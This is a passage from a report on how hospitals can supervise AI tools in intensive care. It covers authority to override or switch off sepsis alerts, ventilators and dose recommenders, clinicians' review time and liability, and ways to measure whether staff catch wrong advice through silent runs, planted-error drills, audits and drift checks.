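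| Staff take over from a machine too late | Long uneventful periods, distance from the bed, or a problem the machine has masked | Narrow the limits, add alarms on the machine's own settings and keep a nurse in reach |

If nurses dismiss sepsis alerts, a manager may want to make treatment compulsory, but that would encourage staff to follow alerts without question. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a paging system that substantially increased the delivery of recommended sepsis care within three hours. However, doctors often stopped the antibiotics early, and cultures were often negative. Following alerts without question would produce this pattern, although the cultures may have missed some real infections, and stopping antibiotics can be good practice.

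Obedience to alerts is the hardest of the three to detect, because giving antibiotics promptly looks like good care. An ignored alert, by contrast, leaves a record that someone can compare with what happened next.

Requiring an examination suits a sepsis alert but is less useful for the ventilator, because a nurse can't respond to a problem that hasn't set off an alarm. The ventilator's safety depends more on the limits set on it and on having someone near enough to take over.

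## Giving named people the authority, time and training to supervise

The woman's ventilator is safe overnight only if the rota puts a nurse within reach who knows she may take over without asking. A hospital has to arrange this before it switches on automatic control. It needs similar arrangements for every other tool whose mistakes a person is expected to catch.

### What 22 experts ask of hospitals

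*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (Cecconi, Greco and colleagues, 2025) gives an international panel of 22 experts' recommendations for hospitals, regulators and medical schools. The panel calls on hospitals to set up AI committees that oversee the introduction of tools and formalise shared accountability. It wants clinicians, patients, ethicists and technical experts to review how the software behaves, and staff to be able to report incidents from within the systems they already use. It also urges regulators in each country to settle who is accountable when an AI decision, or a human decision based on AI, harms a patient.

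The panel worked by repeated discussion, without voting or formally grading the evidence, so readers can't tell how many of the 22 members would have backed each recommendation. The four chairs chose members for their contributions to AI in critical care, so the panel may be keener on adoption than the average ICU nurse. The recommendations are sensible, but they only cover the hospital level. Each unit still has to decide whether a nurse may refuse a dose and who answers calls overnight.

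### Who may reject an output and who may switch a tool off

The table proposes how to divide the work for the four example tools. This division is a judgement based on who is near the patient and who can see a fault. The response times are starting points.

| Person | What they do | What they may stop | At night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse | Examines the patient after an alert and watches what the ventilator is doing | Any output for her own patient until a doctor has reviewed it, and automatic ventilation for that patient | In the unit, with a named colleague to cover her bed |
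| Junior doctor | Examines the patient, decides on each recommended dose and checks the summary | Any output for her patients, and the recommender for any one of them | In the unit |
| Senior intensivist | Reviews doses outside the agreed range and settles disagreements | Any tool, for the whole unit | On the phone within 5 minutes and at the bedside within 30, with a named deputy |
| Informatics team | Looks after data feeds and updates, and investigates faults | Any tool, across the hospital | One person on call |
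| Hospital AI committee | Approves each use, its grade and its limits | Any use, permanently | Not needed, because others can stop a tool without it |

Stopping a tool should take less authority than restarting it. If an intensivist turns off the dose recommender over a false suspicion, her doctors choose doses unaided until morning, whereas a faulty one left running may recommend dozens of wrong doses. She should therefore have a control that lets her stop it alone, without calling the IT department. The committee and the informatics team should decide together when to restart it.

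Some hospitals evidently give no one on duty the power to override software. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) describe a nurse who spends a week failing to find anyone able to override the software that set her shifts. She is a fictional composite based on real nurses' experiences, and her problem is less urgent than a decision about a ventilator.

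Written permission to overrule an AI system may not be enough for a junior doctor. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) suggest in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* that overruling the system can feel like overruling a senior colleague on the phone. The intensivist can help by telling her at the start of the shift that she needs no approval to refuse a recommended dose. She must still decide how to treat the patient, and she should call the intensivist if she rejects a recommended treatment for someone who is getting worse.

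If the nurse and the junior doctor disagree about an output, the intensivist decides, and they hold off on the disputed treatment until she does, unless delay is dangerous. In a sudden collapse, the doctor at the bedside decides and the team discusses the disagreement afterwards.

The committee needs members who work nights at the bedside. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI (Hagland, 2026). A committee of managers may not know which alerts nurses dismiss or which bed is too far from the station for anyone to hear an alarm, but a bedside nurse probably does.

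### A time budget for 20 patients

In the 2026 sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians took a median of 106 seconds to read a case and choose a treatment. That figure gives a first estimate of how much time supervision takes in a unit of 20 patients.

| Advice for each patient | Recommendations a day | Clinician time a day | Clinician time a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 4 hours | 120 | 3.5 hours | 1,290 hours |
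| Every 2 hours | 240 | 7.1 hours | 2,580 hours |
| Every hour | 480 | 14.1 hours | 5,160 hours |

If a full-time doctor works 1,700 hours a year, supervising advice given every four hours takes about three-quarters of a post, and supervising hourly advice takes three posts. The load is worse at night, when one doctor covering all 20 patients for twelve hours would spend about seven hours on hourly recommendations, not counting time spent examining patients.

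The estimate could be too low or too high. The median doesn't reflect how long the few slowest decisions take, so the true total is probably higher. The physicians also worked from written cases, with no patient to examine. But a doctor who already knows the patient needs less reading time, and she would have spent part of those 106 seconds choosing a dose anyway.

Suppose the unit can spare four hours a day for review. At 106 seconds each, that covers 135 of the 480 recommendations the hourly recommender issues daily. The unit can request fewer recommendations, check a sample, or have someone glance at every one. The table compares these options, assuming, as before, that 2% of doses are unsafe and that a doctor who reviews a dose properly catches 83% of the unsafe ones. The detection rates for a 30-second glance are invented.

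| Choice | Time a day | Unsafe doses issued | Unsafe doses that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 480 properly | 14.1 hours | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| Fewer outputs: hourly for the 4 sickest patients, every 12 hours for the other 16 | 3.8 hours | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Sampled checks: 135 reviewed, 345 given unchecked | 4 hours | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| Nominal review: 30 seconds for each of the 480 | 4 hours | 9.6 | 4.8 if staff catch half, 7.7 if they catch a fifth |

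Asking for fewer outputs is clearly the best choice for doses. Doctors lose whatever help the tool would have given with the 16 more stable patients, but those patients change more slowly and need fewer decisions.

Nominal review does better than sampling here if a 30-second glance catches more than about 23% of unsafe doses, which it may well do. But it gives the hospital 480 approvals a day under a doctor's name, and the hospital will reasonably, but wrongly, believe that somebody considered each one. With sampling, the record at least shows what nobody checked. Sampling suits low-risk drafts, but it is a poor way to supervise vasopressor dosing.

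The unit can turn the budget into a limit for each shift. If the night doctor can spend 90 minutes on the recommender, she can consider about 50 recommendations. Once she is due to receive more than 50, the recommender should stop issuing routine advice for the most stable patients, and the intensivist should know it has stopped. If nobody is free to supervise the recommender, the unit should switch it off for the night.

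### Liability for following, refusing and having no policy

Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, and the law differs between countries, so a hospital needs local legal advice. Existing analyses and experiments still show where staff are exposed to liability.

Holm and colleagues describe a junior doctor assessing a patient with chest pain in a busy emergency department. Her department's guideline tells her to use a new AI system, which she has heard is more accurate than the average cardiologist. The system gives a 76% chance of one condition, which fits the patient's history, and she starts the treatment. The patient has a different condition, for which that treatment is very risky. Under the ordinary principles of negligence, she is at fault if a specialist would have made the right decision. But the hospital told her to use and trust the system, and gave her little time to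 think. Holm and colleagues argue that clinicians in this position are mostly not negligent when they rely too much on the advice, although someone who accepts obviously flawed advice still could be.

A developer's contract can leave the clinician more exposed to liability. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes an Alabama wrongful death case involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The court did not hold the developer liable, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Before signing a contract, a hospital should check for wording such as "the clinician remains responsible", because it may determine who pays.

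Clinicians also take a legal risk when they reject correct AI advice. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues gave mock jurors two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed lung cancer, as Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. When the AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% did in the lung cancer case. In both cases, jurors were more lenient when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

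That pattern gives staff who worry about lawsuits a reason to go along with the tool, because jurors judge a doctor less harshly for missing a disease the software also missed than for missing one it flagged. Bernstein fears that clinicians will order extra scans to protect themselves. In an ICU, the equivalent would be giving antibiotics after every sepsis alert. However, these were simulated radiology cases, and an ICU doctor who examined the patient before dismissing an alert would have a stronger defense than a radiologist who overlooked a shadow on a scan.

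The same research found that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate, and that double-checking the AI's results could reduce the risk of losing the case. A nurse who dismisses an alert should therefore write down what she found, even if it is only "examined at 02:10, no new signs". The hospital should know how often its alerts are false, because a jury ought to be told if, for example, 70% of them are.

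If a hospital has no oversight policy, the legal risk falls mostly on the hospital. Holm and colleagues explain that in England a patient might sue the hospital trust, either as the doctor's employer or directly for failing to provide a safe system of care. A trust that bought a recommender but never decided who should review its doses would struggle to show that its system was safe. Where Article 26 of the EU's AI Act applies, a hospital that did this would also breach its duty to assign oversight to competent people.

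Clinicians may eventually also have to justify not using AI. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, discuss when professionals can reasonably be expected to consider using a validated tool. They call this "professional exigibility" and say the answer depends on the jurisdiction. If the hospital has no policy on which tools its staff should use, each doctor has to guess which ones they are expected to consider.

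### The named supervisor as a place to put the blame

A serious objection to naming supervisors at all is that they can be blamed for failures they have little power to prevent. The doctor named on the rota didn't choose the recommender, can't see inside it and may be unable to verify its inputs, yet hers is the first name an investigator will find. Johns Hopkins researchers writing in *JAMA Health Forum*, quoted by Bettelheim, say that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people see the operator as being in control. They found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

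One response is to share the liability. In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws that protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient. According to Bettelheim's report on that policy, the AMA also wants hospitals and other organisations to be responsible for harmful errors if they require physicians to use a particular product. The second proposal seems stronger, because a hospital that makes a tool compulsory has taken a choice away from the doctor and should answer for it. The AMA represents physicians, and other groups prefer to place the burden elsewhere. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, while the device makers' trade group opposes monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk.

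A more radical proposal would license the AI company itself as a provider of care. *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes a model state law for this, written by the Cicero Institute, a US policy group. A state would have 90 days to decide on an application. If it missed that deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa. The bill might give a patient someone else to hold responsible, but it mainly covers AI that treats patients without case-by-case supervision, so it would do little for a nurse supervising a tool her hospital bought.

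Holm and colleagues favour no-fault compensation, in which an injured patient is paid without having to prove negligence. In New Zealand, people can't sue for damages over a treatment injury but can claim from a public scheme, which pays if the injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment, given the patient's condition. If the woman with septic shock received a dangerous excess of fluid because of wrong advice, she could be compensated without a court dividing the fault between a doctor, a hospital and a software company. Staff would also have less reason to hide what happened.

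Cost is the usual reason countries don't adopt such schemes. New Zealand's 2005 reforms, which dropped the requirement to prove medical error, widened access but raised spending. Critics also argue that removing blame weakens the incentive to be careful. The test for an unexpected injury would be hard to apply in intensive care, where many patients deteriorate whatever anyone does. A compensation scheme also doesn't by itself determine whether the nurse's employer disciplines her.

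A hospital can't rewrite liability law, but it can avoid making people responsible for things they can't control. The junior doctor can be held responsible for examining the patient and considering the dose, and the intensivist for the agreed range and for being reachable. Neither should be held responsible for a model that changed after an update they weren't told about. The hospital's written policy should assign that responsibility to the informatics team, the committee and the maker. Leaving supervisors unnamed would be worse, because the nurse would have nobody to call and whoever was nearest would still be blamed.

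### When a nurse refuses

Nurses carry out many of the instructions that software produces. Wells and Park report that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested AI tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors. Nurses in Istanbul raised the same worry in a study by Sengul and colleagues. One asked who would be responsible for a wrong decision, and concluded that such decisions should not be left to AI because it would bear no responsibility.

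On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill on clinical judgement, AB 1979, and vetoed another, AB 2575. According to Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, he had vetoed several union-backed AI bills in 2025.

California's AB 1979 requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can exercise independent judgement when decision support informs their care. It also bars facilities from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person. A physician who breaks these rules comes under the jurisdiction of the state's medical boards, according to a CalMatters bill digest. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, 2026).

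The vetoed bill dealt with what happens to a nurse who uses that judgement. Its provisions changed during the year, but they included:

- a notice telling staff that they may override an output when their judgement or the standard of care requires it, as the California State Assembly (2026) summarised the April version;
- a ban on retaliation against a worker based solely on overriding an output or relying on it, which left the worker's duty to meet the standard of care intact, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026);
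- a rule that developers and deployers could not escape liability by arguing that a clinician had failed to override the output, which the California Board of Behavioral Sciences described in an earlier analysis.

National Nurses United, a nurses' union, backed AB 1979 as a right to override unsafe outputs "without fear of retaliation". In a fact sheet on the bill, the union also warned that employers might otherwise put labour savings ahead of safe staffing. The fact sheet describes a broader ban, covering AI that performs assessments, handovers and clinical documentation. Employers accepted the bill's final wording, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the association as neutral on the amended bill.

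Newsom said he vetoed the bill because the Labor Commissioner would have had to rule on clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. Azra Bihorac, an intensive care researcher who also chaired the panel of 22, points out in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that his veto message did not discuss the liability provision. She notes that the law now keeps judgement with the clinician but leaves open what happens when a clinician uses that judgement to resist a system the hospital has bought.

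The governor's objection has some merit, because somebody has to judge whether a nurse's refusal was reasonable, and a labour official is poorly placed to do it. Employers also reasonably worry that refusals can delay urgent treatment. A hospital can address both concerns by adopting its own rule, without a statute.

Suppose the woman's nurse receives an order for 500 mL of fluid, labelled as software-suggested, and sees that her patient is breathing harder than an hour ago. A workable rule lets the nurse hold the fluid if she examines the patient and calls the junior doctor within five minutes. If they disagree, the intensivist decides. The nurse records one line about what she saw. If she turns out to be wrong, a senior nurse and an intensivist review whether she acted reasonably on what she knew, and the unit applies the same standard to a nurse who gave the fluid. Without that shared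 standard, staff would learn that following the software is safer for them.

### Practising with wrong advice

Telling clinicians that AI makes mistakes is weak training. In the trial in Pakistan, faulty advice misled physicians despite 20 hours of instruction. The panel of 22 wants AI in the core medical curriculum and training for experienced staff, including nurses. Cecconi and colleagues also want physicians to learn to judge an output by whether it is plausible and consistent with known biology and sound clinical reasoning, instead of expecting a full explanation. These checks help physicians catch an extreme dose, but are much less useful for noticing that a summary omits an allergy.

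Practice with deliberately wrong advice lets staff experience being misled without putting patients at risk. The Imperial College simulation could be the format. Six patients at seven minutes each take 42 minutes, which leaves time in an hour-long session to discuss what people missed. A training version should add wrong doses that look ordinary. It should also include correct advice that looks surprising, because staff who learn only to refuse advice will also reject good treatment.

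Nurses need different exercises. In one, a mannequin patient could deteriorate without the sepsis alert going off. In another, a trainer could block a ventilator sensor and time how long the nurse takes to switch to fixed settings. In a third, the nurse could hold an order suggested by the software and telephone a real intensivist, since the call may be the hardest part. Sengul and colleagues recommend education that prepares nurses to question or override outputs confidently, and rehearsing the call is a direct way to do that.

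The unit shouldn't grade individuals on a single session, because even a doctor who catches 83% of unsafe doses will miss at least one of two about 31% of the time (1 − 0.83 × 0.83). But 30 doctors give the unit 60 responses to unsafe doses, which can show the kinds most people miss. An hour twice a year for 30 doctors and 100 nurses takes 260 staff hours a year. The drill is a proposal, and a hospital that adopts it should check whether performance improves from one session to the next.

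### Which skills staff must keep

A doctor who accepts a tool's recommended doses for two years may get worse at choosing them herself, and a trainee who starts with the tool may never learn. Staff should keep practising the skills they need to supervise the tool or manage without it. They don't need to practise adding up a fluid chart by hand if the software does it reliably, but they do need to practise choosing vasopressor doses, because a doctor who can't choose a dose has no way to recognise a wrong one.

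Staff will sometimes have to manage without the tool. An update may fail, the intensivist may turn the tool off, or the hospital may lose its data. Cecconi and colleagues write that a corrupted or hacked clinical dataset could be as catastrophic as losing electricity, medicines or oxygen. If the tool has allowed the hospital to run the unit with fewer or less experienced people, switching it off becomes dangerous, and the intensivist's authority to do so is much less useful. Before it approves a use, the committee should therefore ask whether the night staff could cope if the tool stopped.

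Entering a dose before seeing the software's also keeps a doctor in practice. A unit could also run one shift in ten without the recommender, on days when a senior is present. Patients on those shifts would lose any benefit the tool brings, and the better the tool, the more they would lose. For trainees, more unaided work early on is probably worth that loss, with the intensivist reviewing their doses, because they will be supervising these tools in ten years.

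## Checking that supervision works and changing it when it does not

A unit can name its supervisors, give them time and run drills twice a year, and still not know whether they catch wrong advice. The override rate, the share of recommendations that staff reject, is the easiest figure to get from the software's logs, but on its own it is nearly useless as a measure of safety.

### Two units with the same override rate

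Suppose the dose recommender issues 100 recommendations in each of two units, and 20 in each unit are wrong. Staff in each unit reject 20 recommendations.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 18 | 4 |
| Wrong advice followed | 2 | 16 |
| Right advice followed | 78 | 64 |
| Right advice rejected | 2 | 16 |

Both units have an override rate of 20%, but staff in Unit B follow eight times as many wrong recommendations as staff in the other unit. Four other measures calculated from the same counts show this difference.

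| Measure | Calculation | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Wrong advice rejected ÷ all wrong advice | 90% | 20% |
| False refusal rate | Right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 2.5% | 20% |
| Justified overrides | Wrong advice rejected ÷ all rejections | 90% | 20% |
| Appropriate reliance overall | (Wrong rejected + right followed) ÷ all advice | 96% | 68% |

Unit B's staff reject one recommendation in five whether it is right or wrong, so on average they would do as well by rejecting the same share at random.

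A unit should report the catch rate and the false refusal rate together, because the overall share of correct decisions is misleading when errors are rare. If 20 of 1,000 doses are unsafe, staff who accept every dose score 98%, while doctors who performed like those in the Imperial College simulation would score 71%.

None of these measures covers what the doctor does next. She might correctly reject 500 mL of fluid as too much and then give a litre, which is a worse error, so the unit should also record the dose the patient received.

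The override rate is still useful as a warning that something has changed. If it falls from 30% to 10% in a month, the tool may have improved, the mix of patients may have changed, or the staff may have stopped checking the recommendations. Someone then has to find out why, but the logs don't show which recommendations were wrong.

### Running the tool silently

Before staff start using a tool, the hospital can run it on live data and hide its output from the people treating the patients. *Evaluation and Monitoring*, a 2026 guide, calls this shadow deployment or silent mode. This test shows how many alerts the tool would generate, how many would be false given how staff actually keep records, and whether the tool does worse for some groups of patients. According to the guide, the results sometimes differ substantially from those of the validation study.

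Regulatory clearance is a poor substitute for this test. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the AI devices cleared in the United States to registered prospective trials. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Problems also often appear early. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 devices, 60 of which accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors.

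In a 20-patient unit, a recommender that advises every four hours would produce 3,600 hidden recommendations in 30 days. Senior doctors could review a random sample of 500 in about 15 hours, at 106 seconds each. If they judged ten unsafe, the estimated unsafe rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 3.7%. The true uncertainty is larger, because many of the 500 would concern the same patients.

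A silent run also records what doctors do without advice, which nobody can measure once the tool is live. If their doses differ from the hidden recommendation 40% of the time, and after launch they override only 15% of recommendations, the advice has probably changed about a quarter of their decisions. Reviewers can then check whether those decisions improved.

Silent running can't show whether staff catch the tool's errors, because they don't see its output. The unit also needs a rule for when a reviewer notices from the output that a patient is in danger. The reviewer should call the treating doctor and leave that patient out of the results.

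### Planting errors in simulated cases

In simulated cases, trainers know which advice is wrong because they wrote it, so they can directly measure how often clinicians catch it. Running more cases lets them draw firmer conclusions.

If staff missed 10% of errors, the chance that they would catch 29 in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. Catching 29 in a row therefore supports a miss rate below 10% with 95% confidence. To support a miss rate below 5%, staff must catch 59 in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%. If they miss one error, the number of errors needed in the test rises to 46 for the 10% limit and 93 for the 5% limit.

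Even good units will often fail this test. Staff who miss only 5% of errors would catch 29 in a row 23% of the time, so a failure doesn't show that the miss rate is above 10%. Reporting the catch rate with its confidence interval is usually more informative. If staff catch 50 of 60 planted errors, the catch rate is 83%, with a confidence interval of about 72% to 91%.

The staff drill would provide those 60 responses from 30 doctors, but they would cover only two errors if every doctor got the same two unsafe doses. Trainers should draw from a larger pool of errors that includes extreme doses, a wrong patient weight, an out-of-date lactate result, and a normal-looking volume of fluid for a patient whose lungs are filling with fluid. Most cases in the drill should contain sound advice.

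The unit shouldn't plant wrong doses in live care, because the patient's safety would depend on the check being tested. It can safely test how well doctors check summaries by using old records, for example by deleting a penicillin reaction from a summary and asking a doctor to check it.

The catch rate measured in a drill is probably higher than on an ordinary shift, because doctors know they are being watched, have one patient and no interruptions, and have good reason to expect a trick. The unit can use the logs to check roughly how far the drill result applies. If doctors spend a median of 40 seconds on a recommendation in the drill and eight seconds at night, the unit should not assume that they catch as much at night.

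Observation can also make staff too cautious. A doctor who thinks a missed error will count against her may reject anything doubtful, so she catches more of the AI's errors but also rejects more of its correct advice. The unit can reduce both distortions by using the results to judge the supervision arrangements instead of individuals. It can also tell staff that it audits ordinary shifts, and choose which shifts to audit only after they have ended.

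### Auditing decisions about real patients

In an audit, reviewers judge whether past advice was sound and how staff responded to it. A purely random sample is an inefficient way to find missed errors. If 2% of doses are unsafe and doctors perform as they did in the simulation, only about one accepted dose in 200 is unsafe. A random sample of 100 accepted doses would include no unsafe doses 61% of the time.

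The unit should therefore add decisions that are more likely to hide an error:

- doses that a doctor approved within a few seconds;
- doses far from the doctor's own first plan;
- doses after which the patient's blood pressure or oxygen got worse;
- hours in which a patient deteriorated and no alert sounded.

Only the last group can reveal omission errors. Reviewers should keep the targeted cases separate from the random sample when they calculate rates, because the targeted cases will make the tool and the staff look worse than they are.

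Reviewers also need the information the doctor had at the time, without being told the outcome. An intensivist who knows that the woman's lungs later filled with fluid will find it easy to call the last litre she was given a mistake.

Many dosing decisions in septic shock have no known right answer. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore had five intensivists rate every option. A unit could use a smaller version, in which three reviewers each write down the range of doses they would accept before they see the recommendation. If their ranges for the woman are 0 to 250 mL, 0 to 500 mL and 250 to 500 mL, all three would call 1,500 mL wrong, but they would disagree about 500 mL. The catch rate should count only the doses on which all three agree, and the unit should publish the share in dispute beside it. If reviewers disagree about 40% of doses, the catch rate covers only the other 60%, where the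 decisions are clearer.

For the disputed doses, reviewers can still check whether the doctor examined the patient, whether the readings were current, and whether she called the intensivist before going outside the agreed range. These checks can establish that a review took place, but not that the dose was the best one.

### Learning from incident reports

Incident reports reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to include among the planted errors. They can't show how often errors occur, because staff report only the errors they notice, and they report more of them when the form is short and nobody gets punished. A fall in reports may mean that the tool has improved or that staff have stopped looking for errors.

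For each report, the investigator should ask whether the planned check caught the error or somebody caught it by luck. If a nurse covering another bed happened to see the wrong noradrenaline rate, the patient was safe but the doctor's review failed. The unit should count that failure the same way as a missed error.

### Checking for drift

Drift is a gradual change in how well a tool performs. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that it can happen without any modification to the model, when patients, treatment habits, devices, coding systems or data feeds change. A short check can misrepresent how a tool performs over a longer period. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose area under the curve was about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 within that period. *Artificial Intelligence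 in Gastroenterology* warns that a tool may also stay accurate on average while getting worse for one hospital, device generation or patient group.

Suppose the hospital laboratory replaces its analyser, and the new one reads lactate 0.4 mmol/L higher. The recommender now treats every patient as slightly sicker and proposes more fluid. Each dose looks plausible, so the doctor at the bedside is unlikely to notice, but a weekly count of recommendations outside the agreed range might reveal the change. Suppose that count is normally 42 out of 840. If the recommendations were independent, chance would rarely push it above 61, so a count of 75 would justify calling the informatics team. The unit should set the real limit from its own past weeks, because one unusual patient can account for many recommendations.

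What to monitor depends on the kind of tool. For predictive tools, Ko (2026), in *From principles to practice*, lists calibration, thresholds, drift and alert burden. Calibration means that stated risks match what happens, so about 30 of every 100 patients with a stated sepsis risk of 30% have or develop sepsis. For tools that generate text, Ko's list includes traceable sources, version control, human verification and limits on what the software may write into the record.

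If nurses respond well to a deterioration alert, some patients won't deteriorate, and the alert will look false. Reviewers should find out what staff did before marking an alert as wrong.

Software updates are easier to supervise than drift because they happen on a known date. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends treating each update as a formal change, with preset validation criteria, documented approval and a way to return to the old version. For the recommender, the informatics team could run 200 old cases through both versions and ask an intensivist to review every case in which the recommended dose changed.

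Staff can also become less vigilant when a tool has been right for six months, so the unit should repeat the planted-error test even if the software hasn't changed. The unit will have to judge how often to do this. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on specific monitoring methods as sparse and heterogeneous.

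### How often hospitals check

Many American hospitals say they test their predictive models, and the share that say so is rising. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports the following for hospitals that use such models.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy of all or most models | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Checked bias of all or most models | 45% | 56.9% |
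| Evaluated and monitored models after launch | – | 58.1% |

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes survey questions about local accuracy checks, bias checks, and monitoring after launch. Hospitals reported on their own practices for all their models, not just those in intensive care. A hospital could answer yes to all three questions without ever testing whether its clinicians catch a wrong output.

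*Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study of 2,425 hospitals that found significantly lower rates of AI evaluation in rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas. Radiology adopted AI early, but Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports little comprehensive piloting or monitoring among hospitals using cleared imaging tools in 2022. European hospitals may be no further ahead, since only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU study felt ready for their duties under the AI Act, according to *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026).

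*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a short article, describes a review of clinical AI deployments across 12 studies. None of the 12 reported a formal mechanism for ongoing clinician oversight after launch, although nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil doesn't name the review's authors or journal, so the figure is hard to verify. The title overstates the finding, because a hospital may supervise a tool without describing how in a research paper. The review also covered only 12 studies, so its finding is best treated as a reason to investigate further.

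There is firmer evidence that researchers have seldom studied AI in use in intensive care. In *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,263 studies found by a search covering July 2020 to June 2024 and placed each on a nine-step readiness scale adapted from NASA's.

| Stage reached | Studies |
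|---|---|
| Not integrated into a clinical environment | 1,238 |
| Ran on a unit without showing staff the results | 5 |
| Tested whether the tool was workable in practice | 5 |
| Tested whether it was effective | 15 |
| Integrated into routine practice | 0 |

Nine of the 15 effectiveness studies were about assessing images or videos, and three were about ventilation. None of the 49 models meant to recommend treatment had reached a silent run on a unit, and neither had any language model.

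The review undercounts AI in real use because Berkhout and colleagues excluded models that also covered patients outside intensive care, which would rule out a hospital-wide sepsis alert, and because hospitals use commercial products that nobody writes up. The search is also more than two years old. Still, a unit that introduces a dose recommender can't expect to find a proven oversight scheme to copy and will have to rely heavily on its own records.

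### Recording what a tool may do and why

Units need to link those records to decisions. In their paper on delegated action, Liu and Liu pair the permissions record, or automation scope of practice, with an autonomy safety case. The safety case explains why the hospital believes the permissions are acceptable. It ties each permission to evidence from where staff use the tool and states the remaining risks. Liu and Liu designed both for software that may act, but a unit can also use them for software that only gives advice.

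A safety case for the dose recommender might look like this. The thresholds are proposals.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| It rarely proposes unsafe doses in this unit | Silent run with no more than 10 unsafe doses in 500 | Patients unlike those in the silent run |
| Doctors catch most of the unsafe doses | At least 45 of 60 planted errors caught | Less careful review late in a night shift |
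| The night doctor has time to review | Logs show no more than 50 recommendations a night | Several emergency admissions at once |
| Staff can rescue a patient who gets a wrong dose | Hourly checks of fingers and lungs, and a limit on total fluid | Fluid is slow to remove |

If the evidence for a claim no longer holds, the hospital should reduce any permission that depends on it. For example, if the catch rate falls, the hospital would have reason to narrow the range within which the junior doctor may act without calling the intensivist.

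A tool can also become unsuitable for one patient while remaining suitable for the rest. Liu and Liu, writing on recoverability, point out that a system may no longer be fit to act for a patient whose condition has changed, even if the system itself is technically the same. They want the safety case to name the reviewers, their response times and the criteria for reducing, renewing or ending the tool's authority. If the woman starts dialysis and nobody has tested the recommender on dialysis patients, its authority in her care should end that day.

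The record also needs a date or trigger for the next review. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends including this in publicly accessible records, along with material updates, incidents and corrective actions. Nobody has shown that this paperwork makes patients safer. Liu and Liu say independent researchers must still measure how much work it creates and how it affects care. A two-page record is probably enough for an advisory tool.

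### Loosening supervision in stages

One simple approach is to reduce supervision after a set number of outputs. For example, a doctor could approve each of a tool's first 100 outputs before anyone acts on it, review the next 400 afterwards, and then check a weekly sample.

Reviewing a few hundred outputs can support only modest claims about safety. If doctors found no serious error in the first 100 outputs, the true rate would be below about 3% with 95% confidence, and after 500 it would be below 0.6%. That may be good enough for a low-risk use in which staff have days to correct a wrong choice, but in a unit that receives 840 dose recommendations a week, a rate of 0.6% would mean about five unsafe doses weekly. Reviewing a vasopressor dose the next day would help the unit learn but would not protect the patient who received it.

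The calculation assumes that the doctors catch every error. If they approve outputs without much thought, 100 approvals prove very little. A hospital that loosens supervision this way should have a second clinician independently review some of the approved cases, and should base each step on results as well as the number of outputs.

Loosening supervision may also change a tool's legal position. Nonalgorithmic explains that a draft Utah law on clinical AI separates systems that take no clinical action without a provider's "affirmative decision" from those that act before a provider's review, and requires an approved written protocol for the latter. A tool whose actions clinicians review afterward instead of approving first would seem to need such a protocol.

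A cautious unit would start by using the dose recommender only on day shifts, when an intensivist is present and can review every dose. After a month with acceptable audits, the unit could allow night use with a narrow agreed range. It could later widen that range, starting with the types of patient in whom the tool has done best, much as Jia and colleagues propose delegating only the cases that meet set criteria. Making one change at a time lets the unit see which change caused a problem.

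Each time the unit loosens supervision, fewer people look closely at each dose, so the unit gathers less of the kind of evidence that justified the change. It should therefore keep reviewing a random sample of doses in full, however well the tool has performed.

### Stopping rules for the dose recommender

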